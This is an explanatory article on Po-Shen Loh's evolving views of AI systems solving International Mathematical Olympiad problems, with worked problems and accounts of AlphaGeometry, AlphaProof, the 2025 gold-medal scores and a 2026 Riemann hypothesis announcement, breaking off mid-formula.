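# Po-Shen Loh on AI systems solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems

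## Loh's view of AI up to AlphaGeometry, 2023 to early 2024

Po-Shen Loh, an American mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, coached the United States team at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual world championship for school students, from 2013 to 2023. Since 2023 he has also toured widely, giving talks on what AI means for people who are good at mathematics. In those years AI systems went from failing at short puzzles about fractions to earning gold-medal scores on IMO problems in July 2025 and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. Loh's opinion of what AI can do changed during this period.

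### Loh and the Olympiad

Loh grew up in Madison, Wisconsin, and won a silver medal at the 1999 IMO in Bucharest. He works in extremal combinatorics, mostly on how the overall properties of very large networks constrain their small-scale structure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Coach Who Led the U.S. Math Team Back to the Top*, he joined the national training camp in 2002, after a friend suggested that he apply to be a grader, and the Mathematical Association of America made him head coach in 2013. Under Loh, the United States finished first in 2015, for the first time since 1994, and again in 2016, 2018 and 2019, when it tied with China. According to the ASU+GSV Summit's speaker biography, *Po-Shen Loh*, he has been vice president of the IMO Foundation since 2023, and he founded and runs its yearly reunion of former contestants.

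According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's own guide, *What is IMO?*, more than 100 countries each send up to six contestants, all under 20 and not yet at university. They sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and four and a half hours to solve them, without calculators. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Contestants must write complete proofs, and markers give each solution between 0 and 7 points, with some credit for partial progress, so a perfect score is 42. Only a few of the more than 600 contestants reach it, and in some years nobody does.

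About half the contestants receive a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The organisers choose the cut-offs each year to fit this ratio, so the "gold-medal score" varies from year to year.

Loh therefore knows well what makes an IMO problem hard for a person, and as team leader he sat on the jury that picks the problems. He is not an AI researcher. Much of what he has reported about language models (AI systems trained to predict text, such as those behind ChatGPT) comes from typing questions into them, often in front of an audience.

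### Two questions for ChatGPT

At first Loh did not take ChatGPT seriously. In a school talk described in Roxbury Latin's *Dr. Po-Shen Loh Combines AI, Education, and Art*, he recalled that an early version said one quarter was larger than one third because 4 is more than 3. He told the students that a program that got this wrong was not going to "take over the world".

What changed his mind was GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Cohen (2023), in *The Brilliant Math Coach Teaching America's Kids to Outsmart AI*, a profile for the Wall Street Journal, reports that Loh paid the $20 monthly fee and asked for the prime factorisation of 899, a tricky question of the kind that contests set. The slow way is to try dividing by each prime in turn. For 899 this is about as slow as it can be: the primes to test are those up to its square root, just under 30, and the first nine of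 them all fail. The quick way is to notice that 899 is one less than 900:

899 = 30² − 1² = (30 − 1)(30 + 1) = 29 × 31.

Both factors are prime, so the factorization is complete. Loh had given no hint about the difference of two squares. ChatGPT got the right answer and showed its working, which Cohen calls elegant.

His second question was to find the largest fraction below 1/2 whose numerator and denominator are positive whole numbers no greater than 10,000. ChatGPT got this one wrong, made up some nonsense and apologised for its errors. The answer is 4,999/9,999, and the reason takes a few lines. Call the fraction p/q. Its distance below one half is

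1/2 − p/q = (q − 2p) / 2q.

The distance must be as small as possible without being zero. Its numerator, q − 2p, is a whole number, so it must be at least 1. If q is odd, the numerator can equal 1, which makes the distance 1/(2q). This is smallest when q is the largest odd denominator allowed, 9,999, which gives p = 4,999 and a distance of 1/19,998. If q is even, q − 2p is also even, so it is at least 2 and the distance is at least 1/q. The tempting answer, 4,999/10,000, has an even denominator and is 1/10,000 below one half, almost twice as far as 4,999/9,999.

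Loh used the two questions to contrast repetition with invention. He called ChatGPT "the world's most powerful tool at repeating things" that people had done many times before. He told audiences that a GPT's role is always to produce the most obvious next word, whereas an invention may well be non-obvious. He had made much the same point two weeks after GPT-4 came out, in the Hertz Foundation's *Cultivating Critical Thinkers in the Age of AI* (2023), saying that ChatGPT could supply the reasonable answers and that people were left with "how to come up with the unreasonable things".

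Loh had drawn this distinction before ChatGPT was released. In his 2021 Quanta Magazine interview, he described last-minute drilling in competition tricks that lets students tear an exam apart "like robots", and explained why he did not want to spend his training camp on it.

The two questions are weak experimental evidence. Each was tried only once, on one model, and they differ in more than their familiarity. Cohen writes that ChatGPT had almost certainly not seen the fraction question before, which may be true of the exact wording, but the method is standard. Mathematicians call the ordered list of all fractions with denominators up to some limit a Farey sequence, and finding the neighbour of a given fraction in such a list is a textbook exercise. A model that fails at it may be unable to devise a method, or may only have made a mistake in the arithmetic. Loh's questions worked as a demonstration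 for schoolchildren, but they were not enough to determine which explanation was correct.

Another remark in Cohen's profile is in tension with the lesson. Loh said that when he was young, he liked mathematics because its questions and answers were precise and its logic clear, but he now thought logically precise problems would be the easiest for AI to target. So precision made mathematics vulnerable to AI, while the need for non-obvious ideas protected it. An IMO problem has both features: it has an exact statement and a checkable proof, and the jury picks it because it is hard to see how to start. Loh's position in 2023 did not settle which feature would matter more.

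### AlphaGeometry

The first strong evidence came on 17 January 2024, when a team from Google DeepMind and New York University published AlphaGeometry, a program that proves theorems about points, lines and circles in the plane. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* illustrates the difficulty with a simple example. In a triangle ABC, sides AB and AC are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The proof adds a point D at the midpoint of BC. The three sides of triangle ABD then equal those of triangle ACD (AB = AC, BD = DC, and they share AD), so the angles at B and C are equal. D is not in the original problem. Geometers call such an addition an auxiliary construction, and hard problems often need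 several.

A computer can solve easy geometry problems by brute-force search, trying very many possibilities with little insight into which will work. It lists everything that follows from the given facts, then everything that follows from those results, until it reaches the conclusion. This stops working when the proof needs a new point, because there are infinitely many points to add and each has its own consequences.

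AlphaGeometry divides the work between two programs. One, a symbolic engine, makes deductions by repeatedly applying rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does this one" until nothing new appears. It also treats facts about angles, ratios and lengths as simultaneous linear equations and solves them. For example, given a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it can work out that b = d, since 2b and 2d both equal a + c. The whole process takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. Everything the engine derives follows from the premises, but it cannot add a point to the diagram.

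Adding points is the job of a language model, and the clever part is where its training data came from. Very few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can read. So Trinh and colleagues generated their own:

1. They sampled nearly a billion random sets of premises, each describing a diagram, and ran the symbolic engine on them to derive whatever it could reach.
2. For each derived statement, a traceback procedure worked backwards to the smallest set of premises and steps that proves it. The result is a small theorem with its proof.
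3. The program then looked for points that the proof uses but the theorem does not need in order to make sense. In one of the paper's examples, the conclusion is that the line HA is perpendicular to BC. Two further points, D and E, play no part in constructing those lines, yet the proof goes through them.
4. It moved such points out of the premises and into the proof. A point that had been in the random diagram all along thus became a step that a solver would have to think of.

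After removing duplicates, the AlphaGeometry team had 100 million theorems with proofs, of which about 9 million contained auxiliary constructions. They trained a fairly small language model (151 million parameters) from scratch on all 100 million, each written as text in the order premises, conclusion, proof. Then they trained it further on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions.

The two programs take turns. The engine deduces all it can. If it has not reached the conclusion, the language model writes one more line, such as an instruction to construct X so that ABCX is a parallelogram, and the engine starts again with the extra point. The search keeps the 512 most promising sequences of constructions in parallel, for up to 16 rounds. For Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO, the system needed three added points. Its solution took 109 logical steps, according to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGeometry*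 (Trinh and Luong, 2024).

The team tested AlphaGeometry on 30 geometry problems from the IMOs of 2000 to 2022. The figures below come from Trinh and colleagues, except for the average gold medallist's, which comes from Trinh and Luong.

| Solver | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine alone | 14 |
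| Symbolic engine with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Symbolic engine with rules of thumb written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average human gold medallist (estimate) | 25.9 |

These results are more relevant to Loh's account of language models than anything he had tried himself. AlphaGeometry's language model, like ChatGPT, only predicts the next piece of text. The text it predicted named points that were not in the problem, and with them the engine solved 25 problems instead of 14. GPT-4, used in the same role with instructions and a few examples, raised the total only to 15. So predicting the most likely next word does not by itself rule out non-obvious ideas. A lot depends on the training data, and AlphaGeometry's model was trained on millions of cases in which the next step was an unexpected point.

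Recall is not a good explanation either, because the model was trained without human proofs, and Trinh and colleagues found none of the 30 test problems among its training theorems. The model also did not succeed only by making a vast number of guesses, since it still solved 21 problems when its search kept 8 sequences at a time instead of 512.

There is a fair case for being less impressed. The Fields medallist Ngô Bảo Châu called the result stunning in DeepMind's announcement, but he also compared IMO geometry to chess, with a fairly small number of sensible moves at each step. Purely mechanical methods can also solve many of the problems. Wu's method turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and works through the algebra, without using anything like an idea about the diagram. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) re-ran the comparison three months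 later and found that Wu's method solved 15 of the 30 problems, not the 10 originally reported. A solver with no learned component came within four problems of AlphaGeometry. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27, above the average gold medallist. If algebra can do that well, success at Olympiad geometry is weaker evidence of invention than the same success in a field such as combinatorics, where no such method exists.

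The comparison with gold medallists is also inexact. The test included only the 30 problems that AlphaGeometry's specialised language could express, and people had translated them into it beforehand. The original system solved 54% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and its successor solved 84%, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). Geometry usually makes up only two of the six IMO problems, so even a perfect geometry solver would get about a third of the marks. On the 2000 and 2015 papers, AlphaGeometry solved both geometry problems, for 14 points out of 42, which was enough for a bronze-medal score in those years.

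Trinh and colleagues say that the coach of the USA IMO team, whom they do not name, graded those solutions. Loh had stepped down as coach the year before, so he was not the grader. Trinh and Luong name their evaluator as Evan Chen, a former gold medallist, who liked that the proofs used angles and similar triangles, as a student's would, instead of pages of coordinate algebra.

### Loh and the AIMO Prize

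Searches in English and Chinese found no comment by Loh on AlphaGeometry. The closest remarks found are from a few weeks later, when he joined the advisory committee of the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize.

The trading firm XTX Markets had launched this $10 million fund in November 2023 to encourage openly shared AI models that can reason mathematically. According to the AIMO Prize website, half of the money is a grand prize for the first model to perform at IMO gold-medal standard in an approved competition. The committee, which AIMO Prize (2024) announced on 7 February, would advise on the rules and help design the competitions. Loh's fellow members were the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, the AI researcher Dan Roberts, and Geoff Smith, a former president of the IMO.

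By then Loh had tested ChatGPT on far more than two questions. In the Carnegie Mellon article *Loh Appointed to Advisory Committee of $10M AIMO Prize*, Opdyke quotes him as saying that he had questioned it live in over 100 talks, on mathematical topics the audience proposed. He now said that it handled mathematics on most topics about as well as a strong high school student, but that it occasionally made a mistake and stuck to it "in ways that people would not".

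He then said IMO problems are hard because "they involve many sequential layers of reasoning." In his 2023 talks he had given a different reason, that a language model could not come up with the unexpected idea. A long argument has to be right at every step, so even a low error rate matters. If a solver gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting through 109 steps, the length of AlphaGeometry's proof of the 2015 problem, is 0.99 to the power of 109, or about one in three. If the solver also sticks to its mistakes, it will not recover from the first one.

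"The next big breakthrough will come from solidifying the concept of proof," Loh said, and he thought the prize gave that research a useful target. He did not explain what he meant by solidifying. It could mean formal proof, where a computer checks each step of an argument written in a special language, or a language model that has learned for itself what counts as a valid step. AlphaGeometry already did the first within its narrow field, since every deduction went through the symbolic engine. Understanding AI identified this reliance on the engine as the method's main limitation. The language model could make plausible suggestions without understanding a problem in any depth because another program checked them, but most of the problems people care about have no such checker. The rest of school-level mathematics fell in between, because languages for writing checkable proofs in algebra and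 number theory existed, but nobody had yet used them to get a medal-level score on a whole IMO paper.

On a speaking tour of Chinese cities in 2024, Loh told the South China Morning Post that ChatGPT's mathematics now equalled that of the top 0.1 per cent of the secondary school students he had taught, a far more generous estimate than "strong high school student". He still held that it could not brainstorm creative solutions to unfamiliar problems, and that people kept their edge there. He was talking about a general chatbot, so AlphaGeometry's results do not contradict him outright, although they had already shown one kind of language model doing something close to that in geometry. In an interview with Liu (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai as *四次带队夺得奥赛团体冠军，这位数学家如何看待AI冲击？*, he traced his change of mind to a later result, AI's first silver-medal score on IMO problems,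 in the summer of 2024.

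## AlphaProof's silver-medal score and Loh's argument, July 2024

On 25 July 2024, a few days after that year's IMO ended in Bath, Google DeepMind announced that two of its programs had solved four of the six problems. AlphaProof, a new system, solved three, and AlphaGeometry 2, an improved version of the geometry program from January, solved the fourth. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the four solutions earned full marks, for 28 of 42 points. The cut-off for gold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. The graders were Timothy Gowers, who sat with Loh on the AIMO Prize committee, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems.

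| Problem | Field | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof solved it |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof solved it |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 solved it in 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof solved it, as did only five contestants |

The programs did not work under contest conditions. People first translated the problems by hand into formal language, which for AlphaProof was Lean, where a computer can check proofs. AlphaProof then spent two to three days on each problem it solved, while contestants get nine hours for all six. When *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024) announced the scores to Lean's users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard congratulated the team but asked whether a solver that took three days on one problem could claim a silver medal, since the students would also have done far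 better with three days. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, later argued that the time hardly matters, because engineers can usually speed up a system once it can solve a problem at all.

### How AlphaProof works

A Lean user starts with a statement to prove, called the goal, and types commands called tactics. Each tactic changes what is left to prove. One tactic might split the goal "P and Q" into two goals, P and Q, and another might prove a goal that follows from simple arithmetic. When no goals remain, Lean checks the whole proof.

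Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how they turned this into a game and adapted AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, to play it. A position is the current set of goals, a move is a tactic, and AlphaProof wins when Lean accepts the proof.

A language model with 3 billion parameters takes the current position in a proof, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the tactics, runs the model again at each new position, and concentrates on the branches that look best. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher. If a goal splits into several parts, only the longest part counts toward the score, which favors dividing a problem into pieces of similar difficulty.

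The training had four stages:

1. The model learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics.
2. It learned to imitate human users of Lean from about 300,000 examples of a position and the tactic that a person chose there.
3. People had written far too few problems in Lean for the next stage, so a version of Google's language model Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations did little harm. A garbled problem is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof could practise on it.
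4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. This is reinforcement learning, training a system by rewarding the attempts that succeed. It took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

The translated problems came without solutions, so in the last stage AlphaProof learned from proofs it had found itself.

If its search doesn't find a proof, AlphaProof can keep training during the attempt by generating a very large number of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and training on them until it can prove the original. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past non-geometry IMO problems. It solved 33.2% of them with two minutes of computing on one chip per problem and 43.7% with 12 hours. When it also trained on variants, using an average of 500 chip-days per problem, it solved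 58.3%.

In February, Loh had said that the next breakthrough would come from "solidifying the concept of proof", and that ChatGPT sometimes stuck to its mistakes. AlphaProof fits the remark well because Lean rejects an invalid step at once, which prevents an early error from spoiling a long argument.

### Problem 6

The hardest problem AlphaProof solved is about functions f that turn one rational number into another. Such a function is "aquaesulian" (from Aquae Sulis, the Roman name for Bath) if, for every pair of rational numbers x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

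f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

Contestants had to show that there is a whole number c such that, for every aquaesulian function f, the sum f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values as r ranges over the rational numbers, and to find the smallest such c, which is 2.

For the simplest example, f(x) = x, the sum is always 0, so there is only one value. A function with two values is

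f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x,

where ⌊x⌋ is the largest whole number that is not above x. At r = 1 the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. At r = 1/2 it is −1/2 − 3/2 = −2. To see that this function is aquaesulian, substitute it into the first equation, which turns out to hold whenever the fractional part of x is at least as large as that of y. The second equation is the first with x and y swapped, so it covers the remaining cases. This shows that c is at least 2. The hard part is to prove that no aquaesulian function gives three values.

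A Lean theorem has to state the answer, so when a problem asked for one, AlphaProof needed a guess before it could start on a proof. For each of these problems, Hubert and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, propose candidate answers, hundreds in all. AlphaProof then tried to refute them and quickly eliminated most of the wrong ones.

Some wrong answers are much easier to refute than others. In problem 6, the function above rules out c = 1, but ruling out c = 3 as the smallest value requires proving that 2 is enough, which is the hard part of the problem. AlphaProof needed its days of training on variants to prove this. In one natural variant, the first equation must hold for every x and y, so the sum f(r) + f(−r) is always 0 and the answer drops to 1.

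### Loh's argument

Loh responded to the result in a post. The original could not be found, but an online discussion of DeepMind's announcement quotes it at length without naming its author. The post's author says he coached the US team for the previous ten years and links to Quanta Magazine's interview with Loh, so he is almost certainly Loh.

The argument of the post runs as follows:

1. The national coaches meet during the IMO to choose the problems, and one of their most important tasks is to avoid anything similar to a problem that has appeared before.
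2. They take this seriously. A coach would often dig up a similar problem from some obscure old competition, and the group would then strike out the proposal.
3. A solver therefore cannot get through an IMO problem by remembering an example and carrying out similar steps.
4. GPT passes standardised tests by pattern-matching, Loh's term for answering a question by its likeness to examples already seen.
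5. DeepMind's systems solved IMO problems, so their success is "totally different" from GPT's and "strikes at the heart of discovery".

Loh supports the third step with the example of students. Many of them get stuck the first time they try IMO-style problems, because they are used to learning from examples and repeating the steps.

This was a large change from 2023, when he told audiences that AI could repeat things but people were needed for the non-obvious ideas. It is also a better argument than he could make from his two ChatGPT questions. He had to guess whether the model had seen anything like his 2023 fraction question, whereas for the IMO he could describe a selection process meant to keep out familiar problems, which he had taken part in for a decade.

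### Is it discovery or search?

One participant in the same discussion replied that the problems may be new, but the methods for solving them are very similar to those of earlier mathematics and programming contests and highly amenable to brute force. He called the task a computation problem and cited "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argues that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. He also suspected that Loh had not looked at how the systems worked.

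Problem 2 is a good illustration of his point about methods. It asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. The answer is only a = b = 1. The trick is to look at remainders after division by ab + 1, a number that appears nowhere in the question:

- Since ab + 1 has no factor in common with a or b, a standard result called Euler's theorem gives arbitrarily large n for which aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1.
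- For the exponent just below such an n, the power of a leaves the same remainder as −b, and the power of b the same as −a. Both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a are then divisible by ab + 1, so the constant divisor must be a multiple of ab + 1.
- Going back to an exponent where aⁿ leaves remainder 1, aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as b + 1. So ab + 1 must divide b + 1, which is possible only if a = 1. In the same way, b = 1.

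AlphaProof's proof also uses ab + 1. No earlier problem provides a ready-made solution, so a solver has to think of ab + 1. The remaining steps are familiar to any well-trained contestant. Epoch AI describes AlphaProof's solution as reasonably human-like, but attributes it more to careful use of background knowledge than to high creativity.

Problem 6 better supports the charge of brute force. A person would usually begin by proving general facts about aquaesulian functions, for example that two different inputs never give the same output, which takes only a few lines. Setting y = x makes the two equations identical, so f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x) for every x. Now suppose that f(a) = f(b), and let x = a and y = b. If the first equation holds, then f(a + f(b)) = f(a) + b. Since f(b) = f(a), the left side also equals f(a + f(a)) = a + f(a), so a = b. The second equation leads to the same result.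 The full proof builds on further facts of this kind.

According to Epoch AI, AlphaProof instead applied the defining property over and over until it had a long, tedious analysis of separate cases. The organisers' guide for markers has seven solutions to problem 6, and none of them resembles AlphaProof's. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says one of AlphaProof's strengths is that it sometimes finds proofs that differ from the known human ones and may be shorter. In problem 6, the unfamiliar proof was the less enlightening one. Epoch AI suspects that the style of reasoning AlphaProof used there is a dead end for most interesting mathematics.

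AlphaProof's training gave it a good deal of insight into which attempts would work, so "brute force" is a less convincing description of how it searches. Hubert and colleagues found that the final version could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulated steps of search per problem, while earlier versions could not match this even with vastly more steps. Gowers, who graded the solutions, was very impressed that the program could find a non-obvious construction, and said it was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. So a guided search can both find clever ideas and grind through cases.

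The two combinatorics problems show what AlphaProof still lacked. In problem 5, a snail called Turbo has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns, from the top row to the bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Turbo moves between neighbouring squares. After meeting a monster, it returns to the top row and remembers the monster's position. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees Turbo can get across.

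The answer is 3, though it might seem to be in the thousands. On the first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until it finds the monster there. The rest of that monster's column is safe, so Turbo only has to enter the column below the monster. If the monster is not at either end of the row, Turbo can go around it on the left or the right, and at most one of these routes is blocked because the third row has only one monster. If the monster is at the end of the row, a longer staircase-shaped path works. Two attempts are not always enough, because Turbo could meet a monster as soon as it enters the second row, and then another as soon as it enters the third.

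The proof needs almost no background knowledge, only the right way of looking at the board. Gemini's candidate answers for problem 5 included the correct one, but AlphaProof could not prove it. AlphaProof was weak at combinatorics more generally. Even with its longest training on variants, it solved only 20.3% of past IMO combinatorics problems, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory.

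Loh is right that the coaches' vetting makes simple recall a poor explanation for AlphaProof's score. Coaches can miss resemblances to earlier problems, and an AI system may have trained on far more mathematics than they have read. But no one has pointed to an earlier problem from which AlphaProof could have copied its solutions, and its proof of problem 6 does not look copied.

The step from "not recalled" to "discovered" is weaker. A long search or a new combination of old methods can still solve a new problem. The students who hit a wall are evidence for this as well, because many of them get past it by practising on hundreds of earlier problems, none of which will come up again. They learn a stock of methods and a sense of when to use them. AlphaProof did much the same on a far larger scale. If combining known methods in a new way counts as discovery, then Loh's conclusion holds for problem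 2, and a lot of human mathematics also counts as discovery in this sense. If discovery requires a new way of seeing the problem, the best test was in combinatorics, where AlphaProof failed.

Loh's contrast with GPT also compares two different kinds of system. AlphaProof could only prove statements in Lean. Its success meant that an AI system of another design could do more than pattern-match, not that chatbots had stopped pattern-matching.

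### "More than I can do"

Loh went further in a later interview with EO, a YouTube channel about entrepreneurs. He called all six IMO problems very original and said that AI had solved four of them, "which is more than I can do". He added that the creativity in AI "can probably surpass what we can do, too". BriefRead's *The Only Trait for Success in the AI Era*, a summary of an EO video with Loh dated 22 August 2025, records that he had at first believed AI could not match human creativity. He based his change of mind on the same argument about vetting, which he repeated in a second EO video, according to the notes in Weaving Words' *What you must know before AGI arrives* (2026).

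"More than I can do" is a striking admission from a former silver medallist who coached four winning teams, although Loh was comparing himself with a system that had days to work. The remark also gives little information about the kind of problem involved, and the two problems that AI missed were in combinatorics, Loh's own field.

Whether the result shows creativity depends on what Loh means by the word. *AI Creativity Raises Questions About the Future of Human Thinking*, a WhatJobs article from the same round of interviews, reports that he gives prospective students a mathematics problem outside their experience and then offers hints. He defines creativity as how quickly they can take in the hints and combine them into a solution, and does not mind whether they solve the problem immediately. By this standard a new combination of known ideas is enough, so there is a good case for calling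 AlphaProof's solution to problem 2 creative. The case for its proof of problem 6 is weaker, and both proofs took days to find.

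## From the 2025 gold-medal scores to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, a year after the silver-medal score, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved the first five of the six problems from that year's IMO. Each model scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the cut-off for gold.

IMO coordinators, the officials who settle the students' marks, graded Google's solutions by the same criteria, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Three former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). The IMO confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and correct, but it did not examine the model or how Google had run it. Both companies published their proofs, but the evidence for the test conditions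 is mostly the companies' own statements.

### Proofs without a checker

In 2024, people translated the problems into formal language, AlphaProof worked on them for days, and Lean checked every step. In 2025, both models read the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, within the contest's limit of four and a half hours per session. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that neither model had internet access or tools such as Lean.

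Google used a version of Gemini with a mode called Deep Think, which explores several approaches in parallel and combines them. Its engineers also gave the model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on how to tackle IMO problems. OpenAI described its model as general-purpose. Sheryl Hsu, one of the three people who built it, told Scientific American that the project had depended on grading outputs that are not single answers and on letting the model think for hours instead of minutes. Some of the model's proofs were five to ten pages long.

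Loh had expected AI systems to have trouble with long proofs, since ChatGPT sometimes stuck to its mistakes. The 2025 models did not have Lean to reject bad steps, and each had only one submission per problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) nevertheless credits them with five solutions "without a single logical gap".

Loh's forecast that the next breakthrough would come from "solidifying the concept of proof" was vague enough to fit AlphaProof and this result equally well. It fits this result in the other sense of the phrase, because a language model had learned on its own what counts as a valid step.

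In his July 2024 post, Loh contrasted DeepMind's systems with GPT, which he said passed tests by pattern-matching. The 2025 scores are harder to reconcile with that contrast, because the solvers were themselves language models and one came from the company that makes GPT. If the coaches' vetting rules out recall for AlphaProof, it also does so for these models. Web and news searches in English and Chinese found no comment by Loh on the 2025 scores.

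### An exam with a gap in the middle

Epoch AI argued that the gold-medal scores gave little information about AI's new abilities because of the particular problems on that year's exam. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of IMO problems on a scale where 5 is very easy by IMO standards and 50 is "brutal". The table combines these ratings with Epoch AI's assessment of the solutions.

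| Problem | Field | Rating | How the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it, with a lot of algebra in place of one simple observation about a triangle |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by grinding through |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it in the way people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it in the way people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it in the way people do |
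| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the answer |

An IMO usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 exam had only one, which was extremely hard. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40, so the 2025 exam could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof. Google had already reported in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Even the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, publicly available before the contest, solved problem 3 in one of four attempts, although each attempt was the best of 32 drafts.

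Problem 3 shows what a fairly hard but unsurprising problem looks like. It concerns functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers, such that for all a and b,

f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾.

Contestants had to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) is never more than cn. The answer is 4, and most of the proof consists of putting well-chosen numbers into the condition:

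- Setting b = a shows that f(a) divides aᵃ.
- Trying prime numbers shows, after some work, that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. Only the second case is interesting.
- Suppose that an odd prime r divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = r, and using f(r) = 1, shows that f(n) divides rⁿ − 1. Then r would divide rⁿ − 1 as well, which is impossible. So f(n) is always a power of 2.
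- Setting b = 3 shows that f(n) divides 3ⁿ − 1. For even n, the largest power of 2 that divides 3ⁿ − 1 is four times the largest that divides n, so f(n) is at most 4n. For odd n, f(n) divides the odd number nⁿ, so it is 1.

An example in which f(n) = 4n for some n completes the proof. The problem was new to the contestants, which Loh says the coaches make sure of, but a well-trained solver would eventually try nearly all of these substitutions. This counts against his argument that solving an IMO problem "strikes at the heart of discovery", because a new problem may still need no new idea.

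Problem 6 did need one. It asks for the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that cover a 2,025 by 2,025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and each column. The natural attempt leaves the diagonal uncovered and lays one strip along each row on either side of it, which takes 2 × 2,024 = 4,048 tiles. In a 4 by 4 grid, this method takes six tiles. But if the uncovered squares are in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3 of the successive rows, five tiles are enough, with one 2 by 2 tile in the middle and four dominoes around it. A larger version of this pinwheel pattern covers the full grid with 2,112 tiles. Proving that no smaller number works is even harder than finding the pattern.

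Only 6 of the 630 contestants fully solved problem 6, and another 55 earned partial credit, according to Willison. OpenAI's model gave no answer. Alex Wei, who worked on it with Hsu, counted this as progress because language models often give a confident wrong answer when they don't know the right one. Still, every IMO problem that the leading AI systems missed in 2024 and 2025 was in combinatorics.

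Epoch AI's argument about difficulty is convincing. But as Epoch AI itself says, it doesn't undercut the gain in reliability, which is what matters for Loh's old complaint about ChatGPT's mistakes.

### Litt's warning about research

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called a gold-medal score "obviously immensely impressive" in a comment that Willison reproduced on 21 July 2025. But Litt answered "Obviously not" to his own question of whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon.

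His main reason was that a contestant has an average of an hour and a half per problem, whereas good research takes months or years. Litt thought AI would struggle with long-term planning, staying consistent over a long piece of work, and a lack of training data and clear rewards. He allowed that some of these obstacles might soon be overcome. In a later interview, Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he added that contest problems, unlike research problems, can be solved with a finite set of known techniques.

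### Full marks, then the Riemann hypothesis

The remaining gap at the IMO closed a year later. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reported that in July 2026 two Chinese companies said their AI systems had earned full marks on that year's problems. One was RedNote, a social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, according to Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). The other was Huawei, whose system was built for contests and could use outside tools for algebra and drawing diagrams, according to 钟's *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌* (2026). Huawei's result is therefore not directly comparable with the tool-free scores of 2025, although full marks do include the combinatorics problems.

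On 20 November 2026, sixteen months after Litt's warning, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

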